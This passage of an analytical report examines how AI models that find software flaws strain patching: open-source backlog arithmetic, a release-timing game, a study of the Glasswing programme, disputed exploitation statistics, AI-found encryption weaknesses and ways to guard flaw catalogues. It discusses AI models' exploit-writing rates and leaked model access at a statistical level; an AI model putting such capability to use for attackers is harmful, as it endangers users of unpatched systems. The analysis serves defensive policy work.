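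The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, surveyed 900 organisations about the last stage. SC Media's *Most organizations that miss 24-hour patch window report breaches* reports that 9% fix critical or high-severity flaws in their live systems within 24 hours, and 74% take one to seven days. The other 17% take longer or gave no clear answer. Since a strong model can turn some patches into exploits within hours, nearly all of these organisations could be attacked through a flaw before they have fixed it.

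Miggo Security, which sells protection for running applications, sponsored the survey and has an interest in the conclusion that patching is too slow. But organisations were reporting their own performance, so the real figures could be worse. The survey's headline result, that 80% of organisations that missed the 24-hour mark had incidents involving known flaws, is less useful. Without the rate for the 9% that met it, nobody can tell whether speed made the difference.

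### The backlog as a queue

Anthropic's public counts allow a rough calculation of how the open-source backlog is developing. These counts changed as follows over the 164 days between 22 May and 2 November 2026.

| | 22 May | 2 November | Average change per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | +21.3 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 | +3.2 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 | +18.0 |

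If Anthropic had stopped reporting on 2 November and maintainers had kept up the same pace, they would have needed 1,374 days, or nearly four years, to clear the queue. With new reports still arriving at 21 a day, they would never clear it at that pace.

The counts also give a value for m, the patching rate in the formula for added exposure, N / (m + r). Maintainers patched 532 flaws over a period in which about 2,980 were open on average, which makes m about 0.4 a year. At that rate, an open flaw would wait an average of about two and a half years for a patch, longer than in the slowest case considered with the formula. The comparison of the three thieves also assumed faster patching. At 3.2 patches a day, someone who stole the catalogue in November would still have about 3,900 unpatched flaws out of the 4,458 reported after 180 days, compared with the 2,700 assumed in that comparison.

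These numbers illustrate the problem but are a poor forecast. Many reports will leave the queue without a patch. Anthropic sent 3,225 of them without an outside check, and some will turn out to be harmless bugs or duplicates. Five months into the project, VulnCheck found more withdrawn or duplicate findings in Anthropic's ledger than fixed ones. The count also misses fixes that maintainers made without announcing them.

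The pace is unlikely to stay constant either. Patches follow reports after a delay, so patching was bound to look slow in a period when reports more than tripled. The 680 projects are also working in parallel, and the total doesn't show that one with two reports may finish next week while another with a hundred may take years.

Maintainers also fix the more dangerous flaws first. By May they had patched 14% of the high- and critical-severity flaws Anthropic had reported and only 2% of the others, so the queue's length somewhat overstates the danger. But the queue leaves out confirmed flaws that Anthropic hasn't reported and users who haven't installed a patch, which add to the danger.

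### A mathematical model of overload

Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, models the same problem inside a single organisation. Each of its computer systems contains U hidden flaws, and software changes keep adding more. In each period, searchers find a share λ of the hidden flaws, and AI multiplies that share by k. A fraction θ of the findings need fixing and join the backlog, from which the organisation can fix at most μ per period. The backlog stays under control as long as

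**θ × k × λ × U < μ**

Suppose a system has 1,000 hidden flaws, searchers find 2% of them a month, and all the findings need fixing. A team that can fix 30 a month easily keeps up with the 20 found. If AI multiplies the rate of discovery by k, the team can still keep up as long as k is below 1.5. If k is 5, nearly 100 findings arrive in the first month and the backlog starts to grow.

The surge eventually ends, because searchers can't keep finding more flaws than programmers create. Faghani separates this temporary surge from the steady flow of new flaws, and the long-run condition is only that flaws arrive more slowly, on average, than the team can fix them. In the example, if programmers add 20 flaws a month, findings will fall back towards 20 a month whatever the value of k. But the backlog will peak at about 500 after nearly two years, and the team will need more than six years in total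 to clear it. By then, only about 200 hidden flaws will remain for an attacker to discover. An organisation that meets the long-run condition can therefore be more exposed for years before it ends up safer.

Two further effects make a backlog more dangerous in the model. When findings arrive faster than people can check them, triage gets worse and serious flaws wait behind minor ones. AI also shortens the time an attacker needs to write an exploit. If a fix takes 30 days, cutting that time from 20 days to two increases the system's exposure from 10 days to 28.

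Faghani then connects the systems in a network. The links stand for things like shared passwords and administrator rights, which let an attacker move from one system to another. An attack passes along a link more easily if the next system has a large backlog. As with an infectious disease, there is a tipping point. A small intrusion dies out if

**κ × ρ(M) < δ**

and spreads if the left side is larger. M is the set of link strengths, adjusted for internal barriers and backlogs. ρ(M) is its largest eigenvalue, a number that measures how strongly the network as a whole passes an attack on. κ scales the overall strength of spread, and δ is the rate at which defenders isolate or clean compromised systems. Since a larger backlog can raise ρ(M), a network can cross the tipping point without anyone adding a link.

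Faghani simulated networks of 260 systems over 70 time steps, with k from 1 to 10. Backlogs grew as k increased, and attacks did more damage in networks with hubs or short paths than in random ones. In a network with hubs and k at 8, Faghani compared doubling the repair capacity with segmentation, modeled as weakening all the links by 60%.

The paper's abstract suggests that segmentation can limit the spread better than faster repair alone, but its results table suggests the opposite. The risk score was 0.657 with doubled repair capacity, 0.828 with segmentation and 0.623 with both. In this simulation, faster repair accounted for most of the reduction in risk, and segmentation added a little.

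None of these results use data from a real organisation, and Faghani presents them as a check on how the model behaves. Most organisations can't observe how much a backlog helps an attack spread, so Faghani had to choose a value for it. The model applies the same k to all software, and its attackers don't choose targets or adapt. The simulated networks also fell implausibly fast. Even in the best case, attackers had compromised a fifth of the network, weighted by importance, after about two and a half of the 70 steps. The basic condition is hard to dispute, since work piles up whenever it arrives faster than people can do it, but the simulation is too artificial to guide how a company divides its budget.

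### How an embargo on a Linux flaw failed

Fixes for Linux are delayed further because many separate organisations have to release them. The kernel's developers correct the code, but most people get Linux from a distribution, such as Ubuntu or Red Hat Enterprise Linux, which prepares its own update. An embargo therefore has to last until every distribution is ready.

A team called Xint Code found the Linux flaw Copy Fail with a one-hour AI scan. Iranian attackers were soon using it to hijack servers in the spring of 2026. According to The Decoder, the flaw let an attacker take full control of nearly every Linux distribution going back to 2017. Many other people could have run a scan that short.

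A week after Copy Fail became public, the researcher Hyunwoo Kim disclosed another flaw, Dirty Frag. Kim had agreed with the distributions on a five-day embargo, but it lasted only hours because others had independently found and published the same class of flaw. No distribution had a patch ready, and Microsoft confirmed within 24 hours that attackers were exploiting the flaw.

An embargo binds only the people who have agreed to it, so someone else could reveal the details even if Kim and the distributions kept their promise. Once the details were public, the embargo no longer protected anyone, and users had to wait for patches that the distributions were still preparing.

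If other people rediscovered each flaw at a constant rate of 1.4 times a year, the chance of rediscovery during a five-day embargo would be only about 2%. But Dirty Frag suggests that rediscoveries come in clusters. Copy Fail may have sent many people with similar AI tools looking for related mistakes, which would make secrecy especially unreliable in the days after a famous flaw becomes public. Even at 2%, about 85 embargoes would fail if each of Anthropic's 4,458 open reports needed one lasting five days.

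Dirty Frag is only one case, and embargoes that hold rarely make the news, so we can't tell from it how often embargoes fail. It does show that a secret can leak within five days, and that some distributions may need longer than that to prepare a patch.

### Equipment that may never get a patch

Once a maker ends support for a product, its unpatched flaws may remain exploitable until the owner replaces or disconnects it. AI makes old products riskier because a model can search the compiled program for flaws even if the maker has gone out of business and nobody is left to receive a report.

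Industrial equipment can be slow to patch even when its maker still supports it. Installing an update may mean stopping a production line or part of a power station, and the operator must then check that the equipment still works safely. Many operators wait for planned maintenance, which may be months away.

Some devices can't accept the necessary change. When a device starts, it often checks a digital signature to confirm that its built-in software, or firmware, comes from the maker. The component that checks the signature may be fixed in the hardware. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports an NSA warning that such components may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase. The agency advises owners to plan to replace the hardware where necessary. Owners should isolate and monitor systems they can't fix immediately, according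 to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*.

### The encryption weaknesses of December 2026

The NSA was concerned about signatures because of a problem in encryption itself. Computers commonly use public-key algorithms, such as RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, to agree on secret keys and verify each other's identity. These algorithms are secure only if certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve. If somebody finds a much easier way to solve one, even a perfectly written program that uses the algorithm becomes insecure. Its programmers have no mistake to correct, so they have to replace the algorithm.

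On 2 December 2026 the NSA announced that AI companies had told the government about discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. It urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer algorithms designed to resist both ordinary and quantum computers. In a joint statement, the NSA and two other US bodies said the advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat".

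Britain's NCSC confirmed the discovery the next day. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called it new and valid, and said the agency had learned of it from its US partner through classified channels. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that Whitehouse would not name the algorithms or say whether an attack would need a quantum computer. Whitehouse described the discovery as a matter for national security, did not expect criminals to be able to use it, and told the public not to worry about their bank accounts.

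The companies identified themselves on 5 December. In a joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) wrote that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models and promptly reported them to the US government. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. It is unclear from the statement whether both companies found the same ones.

Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic uncover encryption weaknesses in cryptography using unreleased AI* reports that the companies have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They are also strengthening safeguards against using their models to develop new attacks on common encryption. They did not reveal how they tested the models or exactly when they made the discoveries.

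The official wording could describe a serious but narrow threat, such as a state with large computing resources attacking a few important targets. That would fit both Whitehouse's remark about national security and the NSA's focus on sensitive networks, but neither agency has confirmed it. The public also doesn't know how much computing an attack would need or whether anyone has already carried one out. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography software developer, called the NSA's announcement "not business as usual" (quoted in Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*).

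The NSA and the two companies also appear to have disagreed about whether the research should continue. *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (Khaleej Times, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the NSA had asked both companies to suspend it. The agency did not immediately comment. The companies argued in their statement that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, and they appear to be continuing.

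These findings would be unusually valuable to a thief because a mathematical method might fit in a short document and work against many products at once, and users could remain exposed for years. Philip Reiner, who heads the Institute for Security and Technology, told CBS News that AI companies need to secure their models like national security assets.

### Anthropic's separate results on lattices

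Two days before the NSA's warning, Anthropic published four papers about lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. Two US post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on lattice problems being hard to solve. The papers and the warning were easy to confuse because they came out in the same week. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) described a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled the markets.

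| | Unpublished weaknesses | Lattice papers |
|---|---|---|
| Source | unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI | an internal Claude model at Anthropic |
| What they concern | some encryption in current use | the mathematics behind two newer standards |
| Details | secret | public since 30 November 2026 |
| Is a quantum computer necessary? | not disclosed | yes, for the new attack |
| Official assessment | no immediate and widespread threat | no practical threat to the standards |

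The papers describe a quantum method that could beat earlier attacks on much larger lattice problems. At the sizes the standards use, the method would need far more computing power than the best known attacks, which are themselves impractical. A panel of 21 independent cryptographers reached that conclusion, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*.

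One panel member, Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, said in ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* that even 2 to the power of 1,000 quantum operations would fall well short of what the attack needs. The US standards agency, NIST, reviewed the research and said on 3 December that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards. NIST's confidence matters for the unpublished weaknesses too, because organisations are supposed to switch to those standards.

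### Why replacing encryption takes years

An organisation first has to find out where it uses the old algorithms. They may be in websites, office software, payment terminals, door locks and components from suppliers that no longer exist. Applications and devices often contain their own copies of the encryption code, so the organisation has to update each copy separately. Both ends of a connection also have to support the same algorithm, so a bank that turned off the old one too early would lock out customers with older phones.

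Signatures create further work. Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* points out that digital passports and mobile driving licences depend on them. Anyone who broke the signature algorithm could forge these documents. Issuers would have to replace the documents as well as the software that checks them. Some older devices may also lack the memory or processing power for new algorithms.

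Government timetables reflect this. US federal agencies have until the end of 2030 to change how their most important systems agree on keys, until the end of 2031 to change those systems' signatures, and until 2035 for the rest. Britain wants organisations to have a plan by 2028, move their highest-priority systems by 2031 and finish by 2035. Martin gives the end of 2030 instead of 2031, but probably means the same deadline. The NCSC kept the British timetable after learning of the discovery, while NIST promised to phase out the old algorithms faster but gave no dates.

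Past changes of encryption standard have been slow. The full change from Triple DES to AES took 23 years, according to a NIST paper cited by Qryptonic (2025), which sells help with the current transition. NIST expects this transition to be much larger because it affects all public-key algorithms.

Some of the move to post-quantum encryption is further along than the deadlines suggest. About 70% of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection, according to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*. Large companies can protect much of the traffic by updating a few browsers and server networks, and ordinary users receive the change through automatic updates. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. The remaining systems will be harder to move because they include specialised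 and ageing equipment that owners already struggle to patch.

Replacing an encryption algorithm protects only what people send afterwards. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. If the old encryption fails, a hospital that has switched to a better algorithm still can't protect old records that somebody has already copied.

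## Does giving defenders the model first work?

Defenders have more work to do than attackers who get the same new model. An attacker has to find a flaw and write an exploit, while defenders have to find the flaw, write, test and release a patch, and then wait for users to install it. A better model does little to speed up installation. If both sides get the model on the same day, the attacker will often finish first. If defenders get it earlier, they can search with it while most attackers still have an older model, so more patches should come out before the exploits do.

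deSouza (2026), in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, expects code to become harder to exploit than ever once developers routinely build such models into their work, but warns of a critical window of risk during the transition. Project Glasswing tried to get the most widely used software through that transition early. This can work only if software makers fix the flaws they find and attackers don't get a comparable model in the meantime.

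### A game about when to release a model

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) treats the release of a model as a game of 48 one-week rounds between an AI lab, a defender and an attacker.

1. The lab moves first. It decides for how many rounds only the defender will have the new model. With zero rounds, everyone gets it at once. The lab can also withhold the model from both sides for the whole game.
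2. In each round, the defender and the attacker each attempt one step on one flaw. The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. The attacker has to find the flaw and write an exploit, or can work backwards from the patch once the defender has shipped it.
3. Each attempt succeeds with a probability that depends on the player's model, except that shipping a tested patch always works. A player who fails can try again the next week.
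4. An attacker with an exploit can use it every week. Each use does one unit of damage at first. After the patch ships, another 11% of users install it each week, so the damage falls to nothing after about nine weeks.

The attacker tries to do as much damage as possible, and the defender tries to prevent it. The lab wants to protect the defender, but holding the model back costs it money, so its payoff is

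**U = u − c × W**

Here u is the defender's welfare, which falls as the damage and the cost of the defender's own work rise. W is the length of the head start in rounds, and c is the cost of each round of delay. The lab works out how the other two players would act for each W and picks the W with the highest U.

For example, by the paper's estimates, Mythos Preview has a 31% chance of finding a given flaw in a week, so finding it takes 1/0.31, or 3.2, weeks on average. It then has a 26% chance each week of writing the exploit, which takes another 3.8 weeks on average, so an attacker with the model has an exploit after about 7.1 weeks. A defender with the same model needs an average of 1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 + 1, or 10.2, weeks to ship a patch.

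| Who has Mythos Preview | Exploit ready after | Patch shipped after | Who is first |
|---|---|---|---|
| nobody (both use Opus 4.6) | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks | attacker, by 1.5 weeks |
| both | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks | attacker, by 3.1 weeks |
| only the defender | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks | defender, by 1.5 weeks |

Giving both sides the better model makes the defender faster but doubles the attacker's lead. Giving it to the defender alone puts the patch first, although only about a sixth of users will have installed it by the time the exploit is ready. In this example, the head start reduces the damage but doesn't prevent it. (These are averages for a single flaw, and they ignore exploits that attackers derive from the patch.)

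When Landolt and colleagues solved the full game for two flaws, the best head start for the defender was 24 rounds, or about 168 days. Compared with a public release, it raised the defender's welfare by 3.48 units, while the lab lost 1.2 units from the delay. Attacks became about a fifth less frequent. Keeping the attacker on the older model for the whole game would have raised the defender's welfare by only 3.75 units, so the lab gains little by waiting longer.

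The best length depends heavily on the assumptions. It is 12 rounds with one flaw instead of two. It is shorter when delay does more harm, and longer when the new model is a bigger improvement on the old one. The defender's speed at writing and testing patches affects the damage more than any of the attacker's abilities does.

The probabilities are rough guesses. Landolt and colleagues had GPT-5.1 play five security experts and estimate them from benchmark results. At least one looks too low. Landolt and colleagues put Mythos Preview's chance of turning a patch into an exploit at 29% per week, but in Xiao and colleagues' experiment it did so for 8 of 18 Firefox patches in about 12 hours. However, this ability affects the results least, and the general conclusion is fairly robust. In 150 random variations of the estimates for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, giving defenders some head start was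 best 95% of the time.

A more serious problem is that the game has only one lab, which alone decides when the attacker gets beyond the older model. No competitor can release an equally good model, no thief can steal the new one, and no partner can leak access to it. A real lab can't control when attackers will get something similar, even though it chooses when to release its own model.

### What happened at the firms with access

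Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, studied what Glasswing changed in practice. The data cover all 176,384 CVE records published between January 2024 and October 2026, plus 720 flaws that appear only in China's national database. Mosk matched each flaw to the firms whose products it affected and used catalogues from CISA and VulnCheck to date the first known attack that exploited it.

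The study follows 13 firms with access: the twelve launch partners, including Anthropic, and IBM, which joined in May. The main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms, from Huawei and Lenovo to small router makers, because Anthropic bars Chinese companies from all its models. A second group is 26 large firms outside China that were not members at the launch. Comparisons with them stop in May 2026, since some may have joined when Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations on 2 June. Mosk also tried adding Russian firms, but they contributed only ten flaws and did not change the result.

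Comparing the two groups' totals would be misleading, because a company like Microsoft always discloses more flaws than a small router maker. Mosk instead compared how much each group changed between October 2025 and September 2026, using the equation

**log(1 + N) = firm effect + month effect + β × access + error**

N is the number of flaws that a firm disclosed in a month. The firm effect accounts for lasting differences between firms, and the month effect accounts for changes that affected all of them. β is the extra change at firms with access. It measures the effect of Glasswing only if disclosures at firms with and without access would otherwise have grown at the same percentage rate. The two groups showed no clear difference in trend before Glasswing, and a test using a false launch date one year earlier found no effect.

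The estimate for β is 0.784, which means access multiplied disclosures by about 2.2. Firms with access had each disclosed an average of 29 flaws a month, and access added about 36 more. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose to about two and a half times their earlier level, so the increase didn't come from trivial finds.

The increase was only about 40% relative to the 26 large firms outside China, and the statistical evidence for it was weaker. But that comparison covers only the first two months, when the increase relative to Chinese firms was also smaller, about 27% in the first month and 68% in the second.

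The firms' own security teams went from finding about 4 of the disclosed flaws per firm each month to finding 32, which is the best evidence that the model helped. Their extra finds account for only about a third of the total increase. Reports to the same firms from outside researchers, who had no access to Mythos Preview, roughly tripled, so other AI tools or more interest in finding flaws probably explain part of the rise.

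By the available measures, repairs didn't slow down. The Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes researchers' findings to software makers, records when it reported each flaw and when the maker fixed it. Mosk used these records to rule out a slowdown of more than about 13% at the firms with access to the model. Linux distributions also kept shipping fixes at their usual pace.

These measures cover only flaws that makers have fixed and disclosed, so they would miss any still waiting for a patch. The 13 firms' extra disclosures come to about 470 a month, while Anthropic's roughly 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month. Many of those may still have been unpatched.

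### Did attackers exploit fewer flaws?

The share of flaws that attackers exploited within a month of publication fell from 1.4% by a statistically significant 0.9 percentage points, relative to the Chinese firms. More disclosures could have led to more attacks, because attackers also learn about a flaw from each disclosure. Over three months, the fall was smaller and not statistically significant. Relative to the large firms outside China, only the three-month fall was significant. Mosk calls the decline suggestive.

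Of the flaws that the 13 firms disclosed each month, attackers exploited about 6.5 within three months of publication, both before and after the launch. The share exploited fell because the firms disclosed more flaws that attackers weren't using. For example, if attackers exploit six flaws, the share is 1.5% when firms disclose 400 and 0.7% when they disclose 880.

If the head start had removed flaws that attackers would have used, the number of zero-day attacks should have fallen too. It hadn't, but it may be too early to tell. Before the launch, attackers had probably prepared most of the zero-days they used between April and September. The firms also have only about four zero-days a month, so even a large drop would be hard to detect in half a year. The data can rule out a doubling of attacks, but not a moderate rise or fall.

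The comparison with China also has weaknesses. Anthropic chose its partners because their software is widely used, and these partners are much larger than most of the Chinese firms. Chinese firms must also tell the state about flaws before disclosing them. But Mosk found no sign that China tightened these rules in practice around the launch, and Chinese firms published more flaws in their own software afterwards.

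Attacks on Chinese products also come to light later, a median of 175 days after publication, compared with the day of publication for the Glasswing firms. Short observation windows therefore miss most attacks on Chinese products. In the main study period, attackers exploited only eight of the Chinese firms' flaws within three months, compared with 59 of the Glasswing firms' flaws.

Mosk also could not see whether users had installed the patches. A firm that found and fixed twice as many flaws would count as a success in this study even if none of its customers installed the fixes.

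### Why the exploitation statistics disagree

Figures for software as a whole look more worrying. Google Threat Intelligence Group published *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* on 30 September 2026. The group counted 141 exploited flaws between January and August, compared with 127 in all of 2025, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Only one in 431 disclosed flaws was known to have been exploited.

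ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* reports that exploited zero-days rose from 8 to 11 a month, while all exploited flaws rose from 10.5 to about 18. Exploited n-days, flaws that were already public when attacked, therefore rose from two or three a month to roughly seven. The researchers think attackers may be using AI to turn patches and public notices into exploits. They also caution that one attacker's campaign or one company's disclosure schedule can substantially change such small monthly counts.

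Using AI to search for flaws carries a risk even when the purpose is defence. In one case, Hacktron AI's research agent found a severe flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days after the flaw was made public, and five more groups were doing so by the seventh day.

Google's rising total and Mosk's flat one can both be correct, because Google counts flaws in all software and the 13 firms make only some of it. Mosk's test can rule out only large changes, so it could also have missed a rise of similar size at those firms. Google's study has no comparison group, so it can't show how many attacks there would have been without Glasswing.

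The most dramatic figures come from the Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks how soon attackers exploit published flaws. *AI closes vulnerability window as zero-day exploits surge* (Geenens, 2026) cites the site's 23 July reading, which showed that the average exploited flaw was attacked eight hours before publication. More than 80% of the flaws counted as zero-days. Geenens, who works for Radware, a company that sells protection against attacks, concludes that the window for defenders has closed.

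These figures are much less alarming given which flaws they include. ZeroDayClock's *Independent Reproducibility Guide* explains that the site counted only exploited flaws and grouped them by the year in their CVE number. Attackers had therefore had only a few months to exploit flaws from 2026, and the slower attacks hadn't happened yet.

Suppose attackers eventually exploit ten of the flaws published in January, two on the first day and then one more every three months. By July the count includes four flaws, and half are zero-days. Two years later it includes all ten, and only a fifth are zero-days, even though the attackers' behavior hasn't changed. In May, the site's figures for 2026 were based on only 44 flaws.

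Jericho (2026) points out in *Zero Day Clock* that the Zero Day Clock's data make the fall in attack times since 2018 look steeper than it was, because few organisations systematically tracked exploitation that year. Jericho works on a rival database, which counts 89 zero-days for 2024 where the Zero Day Clock had 320. Many of the extra ones may come from using the date of the CVE record, which can be later than the date a flaw became public.

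Other counts use different rules. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure*, VulnCheck counted 884 flaws for which evidence of exploitation first appeared in 2025, seven times Google's total for the same year. VulnCheck includes old flaws that attackers have only now begun to use. Google's figure covers flaws both disclosed and exploited within the period, according to Greig (2026) in *Google*. TechRadar's *Forget zero-days* cites the security company Flashpoint's claim that more than 80% of exploited flaws are n-days, almost the reverse of the Zero Day Clock's July figure.

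| Source and period | Exploited flaws it counts | Share that were zero-days |
|---|---|---|
| Zero Day Clock, July 2026 | those with a 2026 CVE number | over 80% |
| Google, January to August 2026 | those disclosed and exploited in the period | about 61% |
| VulnCheck, 2025 | those with first evidence of exploitation that year | almost 30% |
| Zero Day Clock, redesigned site | those newly listed in a catalogue | about 28% |
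| Flashpoint, past four years | those in a US government list and its own data | under 20% |

The definitions of a zero-day differ too. Google Threat Intelligence Group counts a flaw as a zero-day if attackers exploited it before a public patch existed. The Zero Day Clock and VulnCheck count it if the first evidence of exploitation, or its listing in a catalogue, falls on or before the CVE date.

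According to Google's figures, the share of zero-days has fallen from about 76% in 2025 to 61% because n-day attacks grew faster. The redesigned Zero Day Clock now counts published and exploited flaws separately, with a warning against dividing one by the other. It uses a 90-day period for each flaw when comparing how often attackers use flaws of different severity. Mosk also used equal periods, so the results for recent flaws don't have the bias that affected the July figure.

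The counts are more consistent on how quickly attackers exploit a flaw after it is disclosed. The security company Rapid7 found that 71% of exploitation begins within a week of disclosure (reported in Pogorelec, 2026). A head start for software makers therefore gives little protection to a customer who takes a month to install the patch.

### How long the head start lasted

An April 2026 forecast was that other developers would take 6 to 18 months to match Mythos Preview. Even if they had taken only six months, the defenders would have stayed ahead until 7 October.

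| Date in 2026 | What became available | Time since launch |
|---|---|---|
| 23 April | GPT-5.5 | 16 days |
| 2 June | Mythos Preview for about 150 more organisations | 8 weeks |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 for the public, with safeguards | 9 weeks |
| August | GLM-5.3, free to download | about 4 months |
| 6 October | Mythos 5.1 through the Cyber Verification Program | 6 months |

Whether GPT-5.5 ended the lead in April depends on the test. GPT-5.5 nearly matched the first version of Mythos Preview on AISI's simulated company network but was clearly behind at writing exploits. Mosk cites ExploitBench scores of 57.2 for Mythos Preview and 40.7 for GPT-5.5. On ExploitGym, Mythos Preview exploited 157 flaws and GPT-5.5 exploited 120. OpenAI's later GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench by 1 September, so by that measure OpenAI caught up in less than five months.

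A competitor's model doesn't help most attackers much if its safeguards work. The same applies to Fable 5, which the US government also forced Anthropic to withdraw for most of June. GLM-5.3 mattered more because anyone can run it without a developer's supervision. It exploited nearly as many Chrome flaws as Mythos Preview. This is only one test, but it suggests that defenders' head start over attackers with no special access lasted about four months. Partners had nearly five months because they had used Mythos Preview for several weeks before its launch.

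The head start was therefore shorter than both the lowest forecast and the 168 days that Landolt and colleagues recommend for two flaws. Those 168 days would have ended on 22 September. Anthropic could have kept Mythos Preview restricted until then, but attackers would have had GLM-5.3 anyway.

Anthropic and OpenAI have since developed stronger models, so defenders with access to them may have a new lead. If developers continue to restrict each new model at first, and the best downloadable models stay 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, the gap AISI estimated in July, defenders could keep getting each new level of ability several months before attackers do. That is enough time for a company that repairs its own code quickly, but far too little to clear the open-source backlog at the current pace of repair.

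### Who is left out, and where access can leak

A head start for selected firms leaves others exposed. Mosk compares Anthropic's restriction to an export control, except that a private company set it. The comparison overstates the harm in one respect, because a patch from Microsoft also protects Windows users in China. But a Chinese manufacturer can't use the model on its own products. This affects other countries too, because the flaws that attackers exploit in Chinese products are mostly in routers and cameras. Attackers infect these devices in large numbers and can then use them against targets anywhere.

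Small firms similarly benefit from safer operating systems and browsers if they install the updates, but the software they write themselves may not have been searched for flaws. Anthropic has widened access in stages, and smaller security teams can now apply for the lowest level of its verification programme. That programme opened in October, about two months after attackers got GLM-5.3, so the help reached these firms after the defenders' head start had largely ended.

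Independent researchers, who search companies' software for flaws, often for a reward, also lost out at first when they had to compete with in-house teams that had a better model. Mosk followed 7,237 independent researchers who had found flaws in 2024. Those who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch, but about two and a half times as many in the products of other firms outside China. They were as likely as before to report at least one flaw in a given month.

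This is a fairly good reply to the worry that restricted access would drive researchers out of the field. Their move may even have helped firms without the model. But an earlier trend could explain part of the decline, and the study doesn't measure what the researchers earned. They may find as many flaws as before and still earn less if the new ones pay worse.

More partners also mean more places from which access can leak, as it did through a contractor in April. Suppose, for illustration, that each organisation independently has a 1% chance of leaking access in a year. The chance of at least one leak that year is then about 39% with 50 organisations and about 87% with 200.

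Anthropic can reply that such a leak usually gives one person or group an account the company can close, rather than giving every attacker the model at once. Defenders still lose their head start over anyone who has that account.

The case for adding a partner also weakens as the programme grows. The first dozen included the makers of the main operating systems and browsers, so their patches protected very many people. A later partner with a few thousand customers adds much less protection but may be just as likely to leak. Anthropic can avoid some of this risk by scanning a smaller firm's code itself and sending only the findings, as it has done for business customers since August. The firm must still guard the list of its own flaws, but it has no account that an outsider could use to search other organisations' software.

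## How can defenders shorten the time between discovery and protection?

Other companies hold the lists of most flaws found with Anthropic's models. According to CNA, Anthropic's Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July 2026, while Anthropic's own search of open-source software found about 5,500 between April and October. These figures don't show how many are still unpatched. Each company has to guard its list until the fixes are out, so the advice for Anthropic applies to its partners too.

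### Guarding the catalogue

A reviewer who checks ten findings a week doesn't need access to the other 38,000. If each person can open only the entries they are working on, a thief who takes over one account gets only a small part of the catalogue. Working exploits need tighter protection than descriptions because they save a thief the most work. Maintainers rarely need a working exploit, since an input that triggers the flaw is usually enough to reproduce it.

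Under OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), reports about other organisations' software go through a mailing list that only certain employees can read, and a security engineer reviews each report before OpenAI sends it. But if the list has an archive, someone who takes over one member's account may be able to read all the old reports.

Limits on outgoing data hardly protect a catalogue, so it is better to limit how many entries an account can open. In early November, Anthropic had up to 8,605 confirmed or reported flaws with no known patch. At 20 entries a day, a thief with one account would need more than a year to read them all, and an alarm could go off long before then. The developer still has to check new findings against old ones for duplicates, but a program can do this and return only a yes or no. The limit doesn't stop administrators, who can often copy the underlying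 files, as Joshua Schulte did at the CIA.

A developer could also plant decoys, such as an entry about an invented flaw in a test server it controls. If anyone tried to use that flaw, the developer would know somebody had read the entry. Microsoft had no such evidence after the 2013 theft.

Tight secrecy can prevent people from warning each other. ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* reports that the partners asked for confidentiality at the start and that Anthropic wrote it into their agreements. Quartz reports that Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic member of Congress, wrote to Anthropic in May that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent cyber risks. Anthropic had changed the rule by the next day. A company can follow Gottheimer's principle and still guard its catalogue, because it can warn others about one flaw without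 giving them access to the rest.

### Should developers search more slowly?

Anthropic acknowledges in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it finds possible flaws much faster than people can check them. A finding that nobody has checked or reported doesn't protect users yet, but a thief could steal it.

Attackers will search the same software whether or not Anthropic does. Silvanovich warns software makers that there is no guarantee defenders will find a flaw first. Google's *Expanding Transparency* reports that the company's reward programme now receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023. This suggests that people are rediscovering flaws more often, although some of the increase must come from the larger total number of reports. An AI developer that stops searching also can't pick out the worst flaws for urgent repair.

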